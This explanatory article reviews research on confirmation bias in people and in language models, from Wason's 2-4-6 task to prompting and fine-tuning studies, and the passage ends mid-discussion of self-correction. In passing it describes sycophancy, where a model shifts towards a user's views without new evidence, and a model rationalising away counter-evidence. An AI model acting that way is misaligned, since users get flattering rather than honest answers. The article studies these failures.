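# Whether language models reason better when they search for evidence against their own hypotheses

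## Confirmation bias and what a test of a hypothesis can show

Confirmation bias is the tendency to choose or weigh evidence so that it favours a hypothesis one already holds. Psychologists have studied it in people since 1960, and computer scientists have more recently looked for it in large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. A model can settle on an explanation early and then write as though all the evidence supported it. A related fault is hallucination, in which a model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact.

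One proposed remedy is to look for reasons you are wrong before you answer, as scientists have long been advised to do. Developers can put this advice in a model's instructions, build it into the surrounding software, or train the model to follow it unprompted. Researchers dispute whether any of this reduces confirmation bias or hallucination, partly because the advice covers several activities, some of which cannot reveal an existing error. Psychologists worked out why those activities fail by studying people, mostly with a puzzle about three numbers.

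### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) tested 29 psychology undergraduates one at a time. He told them that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule about how the three numbers relate to each other. To discover the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers (triples), with a reason for each, and Wason said only whether each triple conformed. They kept a written record, so they did not have to rely on memory. Once highly confident, they announced a rule. If it was wrong, Wason told them so, and they continued until they found the rule, gave up or ran past 45 minutes.

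The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Most people who see 2-4-6 think of a narrower rule, such as even numbers rising by two, and every triple that fits the narrower rule also fits the real one. A student who tests only triples that fit the guess, such as 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, hears yes each time and can continue indefinitely without finding out that the guess is wrong.

Of the 29 students, six gave the correct rule at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. Many of the 22 later found the correct rule. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests eleven language models on a version of the task, reports that 21 of the 29 students eventually succeeded.

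To see what separated the six from the 22, Wason counted, for each reason a student had written, how many triples fitted it (compatible) and how many did not (incompatible), starting with the triple it was written for. The ratio of incompatible to compatible triples averaged 1.79 among the six and 0.24 among the 22. Fifteen of the 22 had no incompatible triples before they announced a rule. The 22, who were wrong, also stopped earlier, after 3.7 triples on average, compared with eight for the six who were right.

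The ratio partly reflects how hard a student tried to refute an idea, but it also rises when a student moves on to a new idea, because the new triples then contradict the old reasons. One of the six, a woman of 25, tried even numbers rising by two, even numbers rising by four, even numbers falling by two (the only triple that got a no) and even numbers ascending by any amount, then dropped the evenness as well and tried 1-17-23. She found the rule after nine triples and nine minutes by varying one property after another. In each written reason she described the triple she was proposing, and she never mentioned refuting anything.

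A 19-year-old student, by contrast, tried 1-3-5, 16-18-20 and 99-101-103 and announced that the rule was adding two. When told she was wrong, she tried 1-5-9 and announced that the middle number was the mean of the other two. That was wrong too, and after three more triples of the same kind she announced that the third number was the second plus the difference between the first two, which is the same rule in different words. She gave up after 45 minutes. Three of the students reworded the same rule in this way, and Wason compared them to believers in magic, who take a failed spell to show only that somebody pronounced it badly.

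The students' first mistake is understandable. Number-series puzzles usually have one right answer, and Wason allowed that the students may have assumed this one did too. He also told them to use as few triples as possible, which probably did not encourage them to explore. But this does not excuse the nine students who went on to announce a second wrong rule, because by then they knew that more than one rule fitted 2-4-6.

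### When a test can falsify

Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought the task showed something more limited. They distinguished two kinds of test. A positive test examines a case that fits the hypothesis, and a negative test examines a case that does not. Falsification is a result that the hypothesis cannot accommodate: either a case that fits the hypothesis and turns out to break the rule, or a case outside the hypothesis that turns out to obey it. Wason's students ran mostly positive tests. Whether a positive test can falsify depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule, and there are five ways it can relate. Take the hypothesis "numbers rising by two" and let the true rule vary:

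| True rule | The hypothesis is | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers rising by two | identical to the rule | cannot falsify | cannot falsify |
| Increasing numbers | too narrow | cannot falsify | can falsify: 2-4-7 gets a yes |
| Consecutive even numbers, rising | too broad | can falsify: 1-3-5 gets a no | cannot falsify |
| Three even numbers | overlapping with the rule | can falsify: 1-3-5 gets a no | can falsify: 4-6-2 gets a yes |
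| Decreasing numbers | disjoint from the rule | always falsifies: 6-8-10 gets a no | can falsify: 6-4-2 gets a yes |

The disjoint case cannot come up in Wason's task, because 2-4-6 fits both the rule and any sensible guess. In the identical case, every result agrees with the hypothesis, but the results prove it only if the possible cases are finite and somebody checks them all.

Wason built his task so that the usual guess would be too narrow. If the rule is "increasing numbers" and the hypothesis is "even numbers rising by two", the positive test 8-10-12 gets a yes whether the hypothesis is right or wrong, so it teaches the student nothing about which. The negative test 1-2-3 gets a yes too, and that yes falsifies the hypothesis. (A negative test is no guarantee. The triple 6-4-2 gets a no, and both the guess and the rule agree with that.)

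Suppose the rule and hypothesis are reversed, so that the rule is "even numbers rising by two" and the student believes it is "increasing numbers". If the student follows Wason's lesson and tries only triples that don't fit the hypothesis, such as 3-2-1 or 5-5-5, the answer will always be no, because numbers that do not increase cannot rise by two. A positive test such as 1-5-9, which fits the hypothesis, also gets a no, and this shows that the hypothesis is wrong.

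"Seek disconfirmation" can therefore mean either testing cases that you predict will lack the property or testing the cases most likely to prove you wrong. Philosophers of science such as Karl Popper recommended the second. The two coincide in Wason's task, but Klayman and Ha showed that they often conflict in other tasks.

Their argument uses a little probability. Let p(t) be the share of all cases that really have the property, and p(h) the share that the hypothesis picks out. Let z+ be the chance that a positive test falsifies, and z− the chance that a negative test does. Then

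z+ = 1 − p(t)/p(h) + z− × (1 − p(h))/p(h)

If the hypothesis is about the right size, so that p(h) equals p(t), the first two terms cancel and leave

z+ = z− × (1 − p(t))/p(t)

The multiplier is greater than one whenever fewer than half of all cases have the property, so for uncommon properties, positive tests find errors more often than negative tests do. Suppose that 10 people in 1,000 have an illness, and a hypothesis about risk factors picks out 10 people, of whom six are ill. Someone who examines a person from the predicted group has a 4 in 10 chance of finding a healthy one. Someone who examines a person from the other 990 has a 4 in 990 chance of finding a missed patient, so the positive test is 99 times as likely to falsify the hypothesis.

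Klayman and Ha thought most real hypotheses concern uncommon things, which would make positive testing, the habit Wason criticized, a decent rule of thumb. Even in Wason's task, only about one triple in six is increasing. Positive tests fail there because the hypothesis "even numbers rising by two" picks out far fewer triples than the rule does. The choice of test also depends on which mistake is worse. A personnel director who most wants to avoid hiring incompetent people should check the applicants judged competent. For a dangerous communicable disease, it makes more sense to re-examine the people who tested negative.

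This correction matters for attempts to improve how people test hypotheses, because a method can work without leading them to run more negative tests. In 1980 the psychologist Ryan Tweney and colleagues ran Wason's task with new labels. They called increasing triples DAX and all others MED, and asked participants to find both rules. Klayman and Ha report that participants ran even fewer negative tests than usual but did much better. They treated DAX and MED as separate hypotheses and ran positive tests on each. *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (Branchini, Burro and Bianchi, 2023) reports that 60% of people find the increasing rule at the first attempt in this version, compared with about 20% normally. The improvement seems to have come from having a second hypothesis to test.

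Branchini and colleagues improved performance in a different way, by giving people a short lesson before the task. They randomly assigned 120 people to do the task either with or without the lesson, which used triples of shapes to avoid giving away anything about numbers. It taught people to list the properties the shapes share, pick one, and try a triple with the opposite property. For example, if straight-sided shapes fit the rule, they would try curved ones. The 25-year-old in 1960 had done roughly the same thing without being taught. Significantly more of the trained group found Wason's rule, and they found it sooner.

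### Choosing evidence and weighing it

Wason's students could choose poor tests, but the experimenter's yes or no gave them a clear result each time. Most evidence is less clear, and a person who has looked in the right places can still explain away what they find. Klayman and Ha noted that researchers had used "confirmation bias" for both faults. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, use it for the second, the tendency to give more weight to outcomes that support an existing opinion.

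Looking for the wrong evidence and weighing evidence badly need different remedies. Someone who looks for the wrong evidence never finds counter-evidence, which is evidence that would lower the probability of the current hypothesis. If the fault is in the weighing, the person finds counter-evidence but discounts it, often by rationalisation, which means producing reasons to protect a conclusion already reached. Sending that person to look for more counter-evidence may only give them more to explain away.

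In the best-known experiment on how people weigh evidence, published in 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper asked supporters and opponents of capital punishment to evaluate the same two studies, one on each side. Afterwards, both groups said their views had become more extreme. But *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, a paper on the dispute over violent video games, points out that the experimenters relied on these reports and did not measure participants' attitudes after the reading. Later studies reproduced the reported shift, but when researchers measured actual attitudes, they found no polarisation and, if anything, a small move towards the middle. People may misjudge how much their own views have changed, and a language model's description of how an objection affected it may be unreliable too.

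Two of the same psychologists then tested a remedy for both faults. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that several biases in social judgement all arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. In one experiment, participants assessed new evidence on a social issue, and in the other, they tested an impression of someone's personality. The experimenters got participants to consider the opposite in two ways, by telling them to and by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more salient. For comparison, they told other participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

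In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than the appeal to fairness did. If considering the opposite had worked only by showing participants what the experimenters wanted, the appeal should have worked at least as well, because it put more pressure on them to behave well. Anyone writing instructions for a language model also has to choose between a specific mental task and a general exhortation.

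Later work gives more qualified support for considering the opposite. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* tested whether it reduces anchoring, the pull of a number one has already seen, when buyers rate suppliers. Among buyers who had seen a high past score, those who first considered the opposite gave cost ratings about a third of a standard deviation lower, and their stated likelihood of using the supplier again fell from 73.5% to 68.2%. Their service ratings did not change significantly. Considering any other outcome seems to help about as much as considering the opposite, according to work by Edward Hirt and Keith Markman cited in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, which adds that the evidence for better clinical reasoning is limited.

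Researchers have not settled why the exercise works. Axt and To list greater uncertainty as one suggested mechanism. If the exercise works mainly by making people less sure of everything, it will weaken their confidence in true beliefs as well as false ones.

### The steps of a self-challenge loop

In a self-challenge loop, a language model states an answer, looks for reasons against it, and then keeps or revises it. Suppose a manager asks a model why a hospital's infection rate fell last year, and the model's *hypothesis* is that a new hand-washing policy caused the fall. A hypothesis like "the hospital's culture improved" would be too vague for any finding to count against it. The model then raises an *objection*. A useful one is that the rate may have begun to fall before the policy started. If the model says only that correlation does not prove causation, that is superficial self-criticism,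 meaning an objection that looks critical but could not change the answer.

The model then has to turn the objection into a *query*, which determines what evidence it looks for. A search for the hospital's monthly infection counts could contradict the hypothesis, whereas a search for proof that hand-washing prevents infection only repeats it. *Retrieval* depends on what exists and what the search engine ranks first, so press releases about the policy may crowd out the counts. In *reading*, the model may mistake the date on a chart. In *weighing*, it may see that infections began to fall two months before the policy and attribute this to staff preparing for it. That explanation might be true, but the model is rationalising if it has no evidence for it. In *revision*, the model may concede the point but leave its answer unchanged, or it may abandon a correct answer because the objection sounded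 forceful.

The whole loop fails if any one of its seven steps fails. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the loop would succeed about 48% of the time.

Loops differ in where their information comes from. In intrinsic self-correction, the model revises its answer without outside information, so it can search only its own memory. Other loops use outside feedback, which is information the model did not generate, such as a search result, a program's output or the result of an experiment. Loops also differ in who objects to the answer. Devil's-advocate prompting, a practice borrowed from human committees, instructs the model or a second copy of it to argue against the answer, whether or not it would otherwise support that answer. When the user objects, there is a risk of sycophancy, in which the model shifts towards what the user seems to believe or want without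 any new evidence. This shift can be mistaken for open-mindedness. Finally, the loop may run inside a reasoning model, which is trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, or it may be imposed by the scaffold, which is the set of prompts, tools and control program that makes a model an agent.

Researchers disagree about which of these approaches to trust. Some would instruct the model to look for evidence against its hypotheses. They argue that a specific instruction changes which tests the model runs, and therefore which errors it finds. Sceptics of self-criticism reply that a model that missed an error once will often miss it again, and may also abandon correct answers. Others would give an objection no weight until the model has linked it to an external test that could count against either the hypothesis or the objection. Still others would train the model to challenge its own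 hypotheses without being asked.

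## The case for telling models to look for disconfirming evidence

Telling a model to look for evidence against its own hypothesis takes one sentence, and developers already do it. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) gives a verifier model a hypothesis about how another model behaves and tells it to write test cases that try to disprove the hypothesis as well as prove it. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) instructs some search agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis before they answer.

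People who favour such instructions point out that a model's training data usually includes the objections to a popular idea, but the model may not mention them unless something in the conversation brings them up. They also note that when a model chooses its own tests, it mostly picks ones whose predicted results fit its hypothesis, as Wason's students did. An instruction might correct both habits. It needs no training or new tools, so anyone who can type a question can use it, even on commercial models they cannot modify.

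### Knowledge that a model leaves out

In *Could you be wrong* (2025), Thomas Hills, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, argues that a chatbot can only evaluate what it has already written. Its first answer tends to give the popular version of a subject, and it leaves out the criticisms until someone asks for them. Hills took the question "Could you be wrong?" from research on human decisions, where researchers have long asked people why they might be wrong. In a "pre-mortem", for example, planners imagine that their decision has turned out badly and explain why.

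In July 2025 Hills gave ChatGPT (GPT-4o) three requests that each contained a known trap, and followed each answer with "could you be wrong?" The first request, adapted from a study of hidden prejudice in language models, was to assign each word in a list to either Sara or John. ChatGPT gave "home", "children" and "wedding" to Sara, and "management", "salary" and "career" to John. The second was a multiple-choice question about a disorder of the Glianorex, an organ that other researchers had invented to test whether models admit ignorance. ChatGPT picked one of the patients described, although "I don't know or cannot answer" was among the options. The third was to describe the "too much choice" effect, in which people who have more options supposedly choose less often or less happily. ChatGPT's description included a famous experiment on jam but left out a meta-analysis of 50 experiments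 that had found an average effect of virtually zero.

The follow-up question elicited the missing information each time. ChatGPT responded that it had followed gender stereotypes, that the disorder appeared to be fictional, and that some replications of the choice effect had failed. In case GPT-4o's training data included the Glianorex, Hills also made up a disease, which ChatGPT identified as fictional too. He ran each case more than ten times with consistent results and got comparable results with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

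This is good evidence that models can retrieve objections they had left out, but much weaker evidence that the question makes them more accurate. Hills judged the outcomes by reading them, without a scoring scheme, and did not compare his question with any other follow-up. He also knew in advance that every first answer had a fault, so a model that replies "yes, I could be wrong" to everything would have passed. All three of the replies he printed begin with a version of those words. ChatGPT also didn't correct much. It offered to redo the word list if the user gave it a different basis, and it ended the third reply by calling the choice effect real under certain conditions. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists a later journal version of the paper, with a title about such prompts helping models identify their own biases. That title fits the evidence better than the original, which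 used the word "debiasing".

### Wason's game, played by language models

Jhaveri and colleagues followed up on the second observation by measuring how models choose their tests. They gave each model a triple and instructions close to Wason's. The model guessed the hidden rule, proposed a new triple, was told whether it fit the rule, guessed again, and so on for 45 turns. Every starting triple fits four different rules, and each rule is the hidden one in a separate game. For example, 97-67-37 fits "all prime numbers", "no number larger than the one before", "all positive" and "contains a prime". There are four sets of four rules, with five starting triples per set, which makes 80 games.

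Unlike Wason's students, the models got no feedback on whether their guesses were right. A game counted as a success if any guess matched the hidden rule, even one that the model dropped a turn later. So a successful model proposed the right rule at some point but may not have identified it as correct.

Jhaveri and colleagues measured confirmation bias with Wason's ratio of incompatible to compatible triples, but they compared each triple only with the guess the model had announced just before it. If the guess is "all prime numbers", then 11-7-5 is compatible with it and 9-8-4 is incompatible. A ratio of 0.15 means that about one test in eight was incompatible with the guess. Unlike Wason's version, this ratio does not rise merely because the model changes its hypothesis.

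It still treats every positive test as a sign of bias, which Klayman and Ha showed is a mistake when the hypothesis is too broad. Some of the hidden rules are narrow enough that a model's guess can be too broad. If the rule is "all end with 1" and the model guesses "all odd", testing 33-25-17, which fits the guess, gets a no and proves the guess wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that most of their rules are broad.

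The researchers compared the plain instructions with two prompts that borrow from successful experiments on people. In their sample game for the plain instructions, the rule is "all even" and the starting triple is 12, −36, −36. The model guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal. It tries 2-4-4 and then 4-6-6, gets a yes both times, and keeps its guess.

The *Think-in-Opposites* prompt tells the model to do before each test what Branchini and colleagues taught people to do. If a triple with the opposite feature still fits, the feature probably does not matter. In the sample game, the model would notice the two equal numbers, try 2-4-6, hear yes, and have to give up its guess. (The transcript in the paper has the answer to 2-4-6 as no, which must be a slip, since all three numbers are even.)

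The *Dual-Goal* prompt uses the DAX and MED labels from Tweney's experiment, and the model has to state both rules each time it guesses. In the sample game, its rules are that DAX triples have equal second and third numbers and MED triples do not. It then tests 2-4-6, gets the answer "DAX", and changes its DAX rule to "all three numbers are even". When it tests 2-4-5, the answer is "MED".

The Think-in-Opposites prompt lays out a procedure and ends by recommending both tests that would confirm the current idea and tests that would contradict it. The Dual-Goal prompt does not mention disproof. Simply telling a model to look for evidence against its hypothesis is vaguer than either prompt and might help less.

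### Which models improved

According to the abstract, prompts of this kind raised rule discovery from 42% to 56% on average. The sentence reads as though it covered all eleven of the language models tested. In fact there were eight models. Three of them, from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3 family, played twice, once with thinking mode on, so that they wrote out long reasoning before each move, and once with it off. That makes eleven configurations, six with thinking and five without. (The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.)

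| Configuration | Success, plain | Success, Think-in-Opposites | Success, Dual-Goal | Ratio, plain | Ratio, Think-in-Opposites | Ratio, Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With thinking** | | | | | | |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73% | 78% | 78% | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 59% | 58% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 61% | 60% | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 35% | 46% | 50% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
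| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 48% | 58% | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 36% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| *Average success* | 42% | 55% | 57% | | | |
| **Without thinking** | | | | | | |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 36% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 29% | 13% | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% | 38% | 20% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 16% | 14% | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
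| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 6% | 8% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| *Average success* | 19% | 25% | 13% | | | |

The 42% and 56% averages cover only the six thinking configurations, and the 56% also averages over the two prompts. The other five configurations rose from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites and fell to 13% with Dual-Goal. Across all eleven, the average rose from 32% to 41% with one prompt and to 37% with the other. Jhaveri and colleagues separate the two groups later in the paper, where they describe the results without thinking as mixed.

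Those models may never have had a proper chance to follow the advice. The Think-in-Opposites prompt included an instruction to think before proposing a triple, but the required format was a single line containing the triple. With thinking off, the models wrote between 6 and 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn, whereas five of the six thinking models wrote between 1,000 and 2,300 on average under the two prompts. (The paper gives no figures for the sixth, Gemini-2.5-Pro.) A fairer trial would have let the non-thinking models write out their reasoning. Testing also barely helped GPT-4o. With the plain instructions, it solved nine of its 80 games, all with its opening guess, before it had tested anything.

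The evidence is strong for the thinking models, all six of which improved with both prompts. When Jhaveri and colleagues shuffled the results between the plain and prompted games 50,000 times, no shuffle produced an average gain as large as the real one. The best-performing model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, gained the least. It solved 58 games with the plain instructions and 62 with either prompt, so a stronger model may have little left to gain on this task.

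The prompts do not seem to have worked just by making the models reason for longer. Qwen3-8B wrote nearly twice as much per turn with Dual-Goal, but Qwen3-14B wrote almost exactly as much as before and went from 34% to 58%, and QwQ-32B improved with Think-in-Opposites while writing less. A harder objection to answer is that the experiment had no comparison prompt of similar length that merely urged care, so Jhaveri and colleagues cannot rule out that other sensible advice would have worked as well. Lord, Lepper and Preston's experiments on people included such a comparison, the appeal to fairness.

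The evidence is mixed on whether the prompts helped by making the models run more negative tests. Among thinking models, the ratio of negative tests rose in every case, and configurations with higher ratios generally found more rules. But turning on thinking mode raised Qwen3-14B's success from 23% to 34% while lowering its ratio from 0.72 to 0.19, and the two other Qwen3 models show the same pattern. So a model can get better at this game while running a smaller share of negative tests. The high ratios without thinking may also be partly accidental, since a model that answers in one line can easily propose a triple that breaks its own rule by mistake.

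A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix makes the explanation even less certain. Jhaveri and colleagues gave the three Qwen3 models, with thinking on, a list of candidate rules, told them that all were equally likely, and allowed them only four tests and five guesses. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger models, from 0.87 to 1.91 and from 1.00 to 2.05, but one model's success rate stayed at 79% and the other's rose only from 77% to 79%, or two more games out of 96. Only the smallest model's success rate rose noticeably, from 69% to 78%.

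Jhaveri and colleagues think this version was too easy to leave much room for improvement, and they may be right, since a list of rules makes lucky guesses more likely. Alternatively, the prompt may mainly help models in the full game generate rules they would otherwise have missed, and they don't need that help when given a list. That would fit Tweney's experiment, where a second hypothesis seems to have helped people more than negative tests did.

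The gains also depend on the kind of rule. Across the six thinking models, Dual-Goal raised success on rules about sign, such as "all positive", from 14% to 72%, but lowered it on rules about number properties, such as "all prime numbers", from 65% to 57%. Rules about sign account for only 15 of the 80 games but for most of Dual-Goal's net gain. Perhaps having to describe the triples outside the rule leads a model to negative numbers sooner. Think-in-Opposites is the better candidate for general advice because it helped more evenly. It raised success on all four kinds of rule, most of all on rules about odd and even numbers (from 26% to 50%).

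### Beyond number triples

To see whether the prompts help with more than number puzzles, Jhaveri and colleagues tried Think-in-Opposites on the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists designed to study how children reason about causes. Some of the objects in a room are "blickets", and a machine turns on when the right ones are on top of it. The model has to work out which objects are blickets and whether the machine needs all of them, at least one, or exactly one. Suppose it believes that objects 0, 2 and 3 are the blickets and that the machine needs at least two of them. Objects 0 and 1 should then not turn on the machine, because only object 0 is a blicket. If they do, the hypothesis is wrong.

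The results over 192 games resemble those for triples. All five thinking models improved, but Qwen3-32B, which went from 57% to 86%, accounts for more than half of the group's gain. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B gained 8 and 11 percentage points, while DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B and QwQ-32B gained only two each. Without thinking, two models improved and two, again including Qwen3-32B, got worse. Qwen3-32B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.33, so it ran more negative tests, but its success fell from 64% to 56%.

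An instruction helps only when someone includes it, so Jhaveri and colleagues tried to build the habit into two Qwen3 models by fine-tuning them, or training them further on selected examples. A "teacher" model played 1,600 games with the Think-in-Opposites prompt. A "student" model, given only the plain instructions, learned to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and choice of test. The examples included games the teacher lost, because the aim was to pass on a way of testing. The hidden rules in the training games differed from those in the 80 test games.

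After training on its own prompted games, Qwen3-32B went from 41% to 64% on the test games, slightly above the 61% it had reached with the prompt alone. Qwen3-8B went from 21% to 35% after training on its own games, a gain just short of statistical significance, and to 59% after training on the larger model's prompted games. Part of the gain to 59% came from imitating a better player, because training on the larger model's unprompted games raised Qwen3-8B's score to 44%. On the Blicket test, which was not used in training, the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B scored 77%, well above its original 57% but below the 86% it had reached with the prompt. Qwen3-8B's score on that test barely changed after fine-tuning.

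Jhaveri and colleagues then tested the two models that had learned from their own games on hard competition mathematics, without reminding them to think in opposites. If an answer was wrong, they told the model so and asked it to review its working, up to five times. On AIME 2025, a contest for American high-school students, the original Qwen3-8B eventually solved 33% of the problems and the fine-tuned version 60%. On a harder set called Beyond AIME, the figures were 30% and 40%. Qwen3-32B gained seven percentage points on AIME 2025 and two on Beyond AIME, but neither gain was statistically significant.

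Practice on number triples surprisingly helped with contest mathematics, which suggests that the models learned something general about abandoning a failed approach. But the experimenters always told a model when its answer was wrong, which nobody would do in ordinary use. Fine-tuning helped models recover from errors after someone had pointed them out, but the test didn't measure whether they would have noticed the errors on their own.

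The starting score of 33% is also oddly low. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-8B scores 67.3% on AIME 2025 with thinking on and 20.9% with it off. Even after fine-tuning and with up to six attempts, the model scored below that 67.3%. Something in the set-up probably lowered its score, perhaps the request for concise working or a limit on length, and the fine-tuning may have reduced that effect. The contest has only 30 problems, so the whole improvement amounts to eight more problems solved.

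### Models that run negative tests unprompted

Some newer reasoning models already do much of what the prompts recommend. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) had 12 models each play 100 games that used words in place of numbers. The player sees three items that share a hidden property, then proposes three more and gives its current hypothesis and reasons. A second copy of the same model, which knows the answer, says whether the proposed items conform. The player has 20 turns, can announce an answer at any time, and is told if it is wrong. Its instructions do not recommend looking for counter-evidence.

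In one game, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat saw a thermoreceptor, a lateral line (a sense organ in fish) and a third eye. After three tests it answered that the property was "sense organ", which was wrong. Two turns later it tested a heart, a kidney and a lung to find out whether organs with no role in sensation would also fit. They did, and on the seventh turn it gave the right answer, "body parts". More sense organs would also have fit, but they would not have shown that the property was broader.

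GPT-5.2-Chat solved the most games, 75%, and GPT-OSS-120B solved 68%. Among the models that do not write out long reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, solving 41%. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without long reasoning. Across all 12 models, the share of positive tests had a rank correlation of −0.78 with success, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed. Reasoning did not guarantee a good result, as two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, solved only 12% and 21%.

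The correlation is strong partly because of how Bertolazzi and colleagues built the games. They chose a broad category, such as "animal", and drew the three opening items from a narrower one inside it, such as "vertebrate". The player's first hypothesis is therefore nearly always too narrow, and only a negative test can refute a hypothesis that is too narrow. They chose this design with Klayman and Ha's argument in mind, and do not claim that negative tests are always better. They also had GPT-5-Mini label the hypothesis behind every test, and for almost every model it labeled more than half as too narrow.

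A model that ran negative tests whatever its hypothesis would therefore do well in FalsifyBench. It would do badly if its hypotheses were too broad, for instance if it guessed "animal" when the answer was "bird" and then tested only plants and furniture. We would need both games where hypotheses tend to be too narrow and games where they tend to be too broad to find out whether GPT-5.2-Chat chooses tests to suit its hypothesis or just prefers negative ones. The correlation is also weak evidence about subjects where the property in question is rare and positive tests usually find errors faster.

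Better models may also reason well and test well without the testing causing the better reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues partly address this by comparing games played by the same model. In the games GPT-5.2-Chat won, 20% of its tests were positive, compared with 50% in the games it lost. The link between positive tests and losing remains after they control for differences between models and for wrong replies from the second copy. But they do not control for the difficulty of each category. "Artifact" was by far the hardest, with most models solving 30% of those games or fewer, and it also drew the most positive tests. Players may fall back on positive tests when they have run out of ideas. The study also cannot show that instructing the models to test differently would have helped, because nobody gave them that instruction.

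One of GPT-5.2-Chat's defeats shows that a player can run many negative tests and still lose. The hidden property was "artifact", and the opening items were a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid. Nine of the model's 14 tests were negative, and the early ones showed that the items did not need coils, and then that they did not need to be electrical. But after a few wrong answers, the model began to look for patterns in spelling. It guessed that every word contained the letter "o" and tested "chair", "car" and "computer". All three items fit the hidden property, although "chair" and "car" have no "o", which disproved the hypothesis. The model misread this counter-evidence and gave the hypothesis as its answer, on the grounds that all three words contained an "o". GPT-5.2-Chat made such guesses about spelling or sound in 92% of the games it lost.

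An instruction to test more would not have fixed that, and a newer experiment suggests that the problem is common. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) has agents explore an artificial world and counts how many blocks of its hidden structure they uncover. Across five models, a scaffold that made agents try to falsify their ideas changed how they investigated but raised the count by only 0.26 of a block on average. The margin of error was −0.03 to 0.56, so the true effect could be zero. Periodic self-criticism did about as well (0.23) with roughly a twentieth of the extra model calls. The hardest things to discover were links that join several parts of the world at once. In 118 runs with one of three added scaffolds, agents gathered the complete evidence for such a link in three runs and worked out what the link did in only one.

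## The case that a model cannot usefully criticise itself

In the number and word games, a model that tested its hypothesis got new information, because each test returned a yes or no. A model that criticises its own answer without a search, a tool or an experiment gets no such feedback. It checks the answer with the same knowledge that produced it and, sceptics argue, makes the same errors. Suppose a model treats every fourth year as a leap year, without exception, and counts the days from 1890 to 1910. Its total will be one day too high, because 1900 was not a leap year. If the model checks the total by the same rule, it will not find the error.

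The model will still produce an objection when asked for one. But it would probably have objected to a correct answer too, in which case the objection is little reason to think the answer is wrong.

### What an objection is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the probability that an answer is right after a critic has objected to it. Suppose 700 of a model's 1,000 answers are right, and a critic objects to 90% of the wrong answers but also to 80% of the right ones. It then objects to 270 wrong answers and 560 right ones, so an objection lowers the probability that an answer is right only from 70% to about 67%. If the critic objected to only 30% of the right answers, it would object to 210 of them, and the probability would fall to about 44%.

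In odds form, the rule is

odds that the answer is wrong, after an objection = odds before × (share of wrong answers the critic objects to ÷ share of right answers it objects to)

The fraction in brackets is the critic's discrimination. It is 1.125 for the first critic (90 ÷ 80) and 3 for the second (90 ÷ 30). A critic that objects to everything has a discrimination of 1, and its objections are worthless however well it argues them. Sceptics expect self-criticism to score near 1 because the critic misses mistakes it would have made itself, which lowers the numerator, and asking it for objections raises the denominator.

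A critic's approval is also evidence. An answer is 82% likely to be right if the first critic approves it, and 94% likely if the second does. Asking the same critic again adds less evidence than the formula might suggest, because its second objection may rest on the same mistaken belief as its first. Even a good objection does not justify every revision. If an objection leaves an answer 44% likely to be right, changing the answer helps only if the replacement is more than 44% likely to be right.

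To measure how well a critic discriminates between right and wrong answers, an experimenter has to show it both. Hills asked ChatGPT "could you be wrong?" only about answers he knew to be faulty, so he measured how often it criticised wrong answers but not how often it would criticise right ones.

### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

Two early papers on self-criticism reported gains on a range of tasks. In Self-Refine, published by Aman Madaan and colleagues in 2023, a model comments on its own draft and rewrites it. In Reflexion, published by Noah Shinn and colleagues the same year, an agent writes a note about why an attempt failed and reads it before trying again.

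Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that some of these gains came from information the model would not normally have. In earlier reasoning experiments with Reflexion and a similar method called RCI, researchers had compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop when they matched. The model therefore revised only wrong answers and had no chance to change a correct one.

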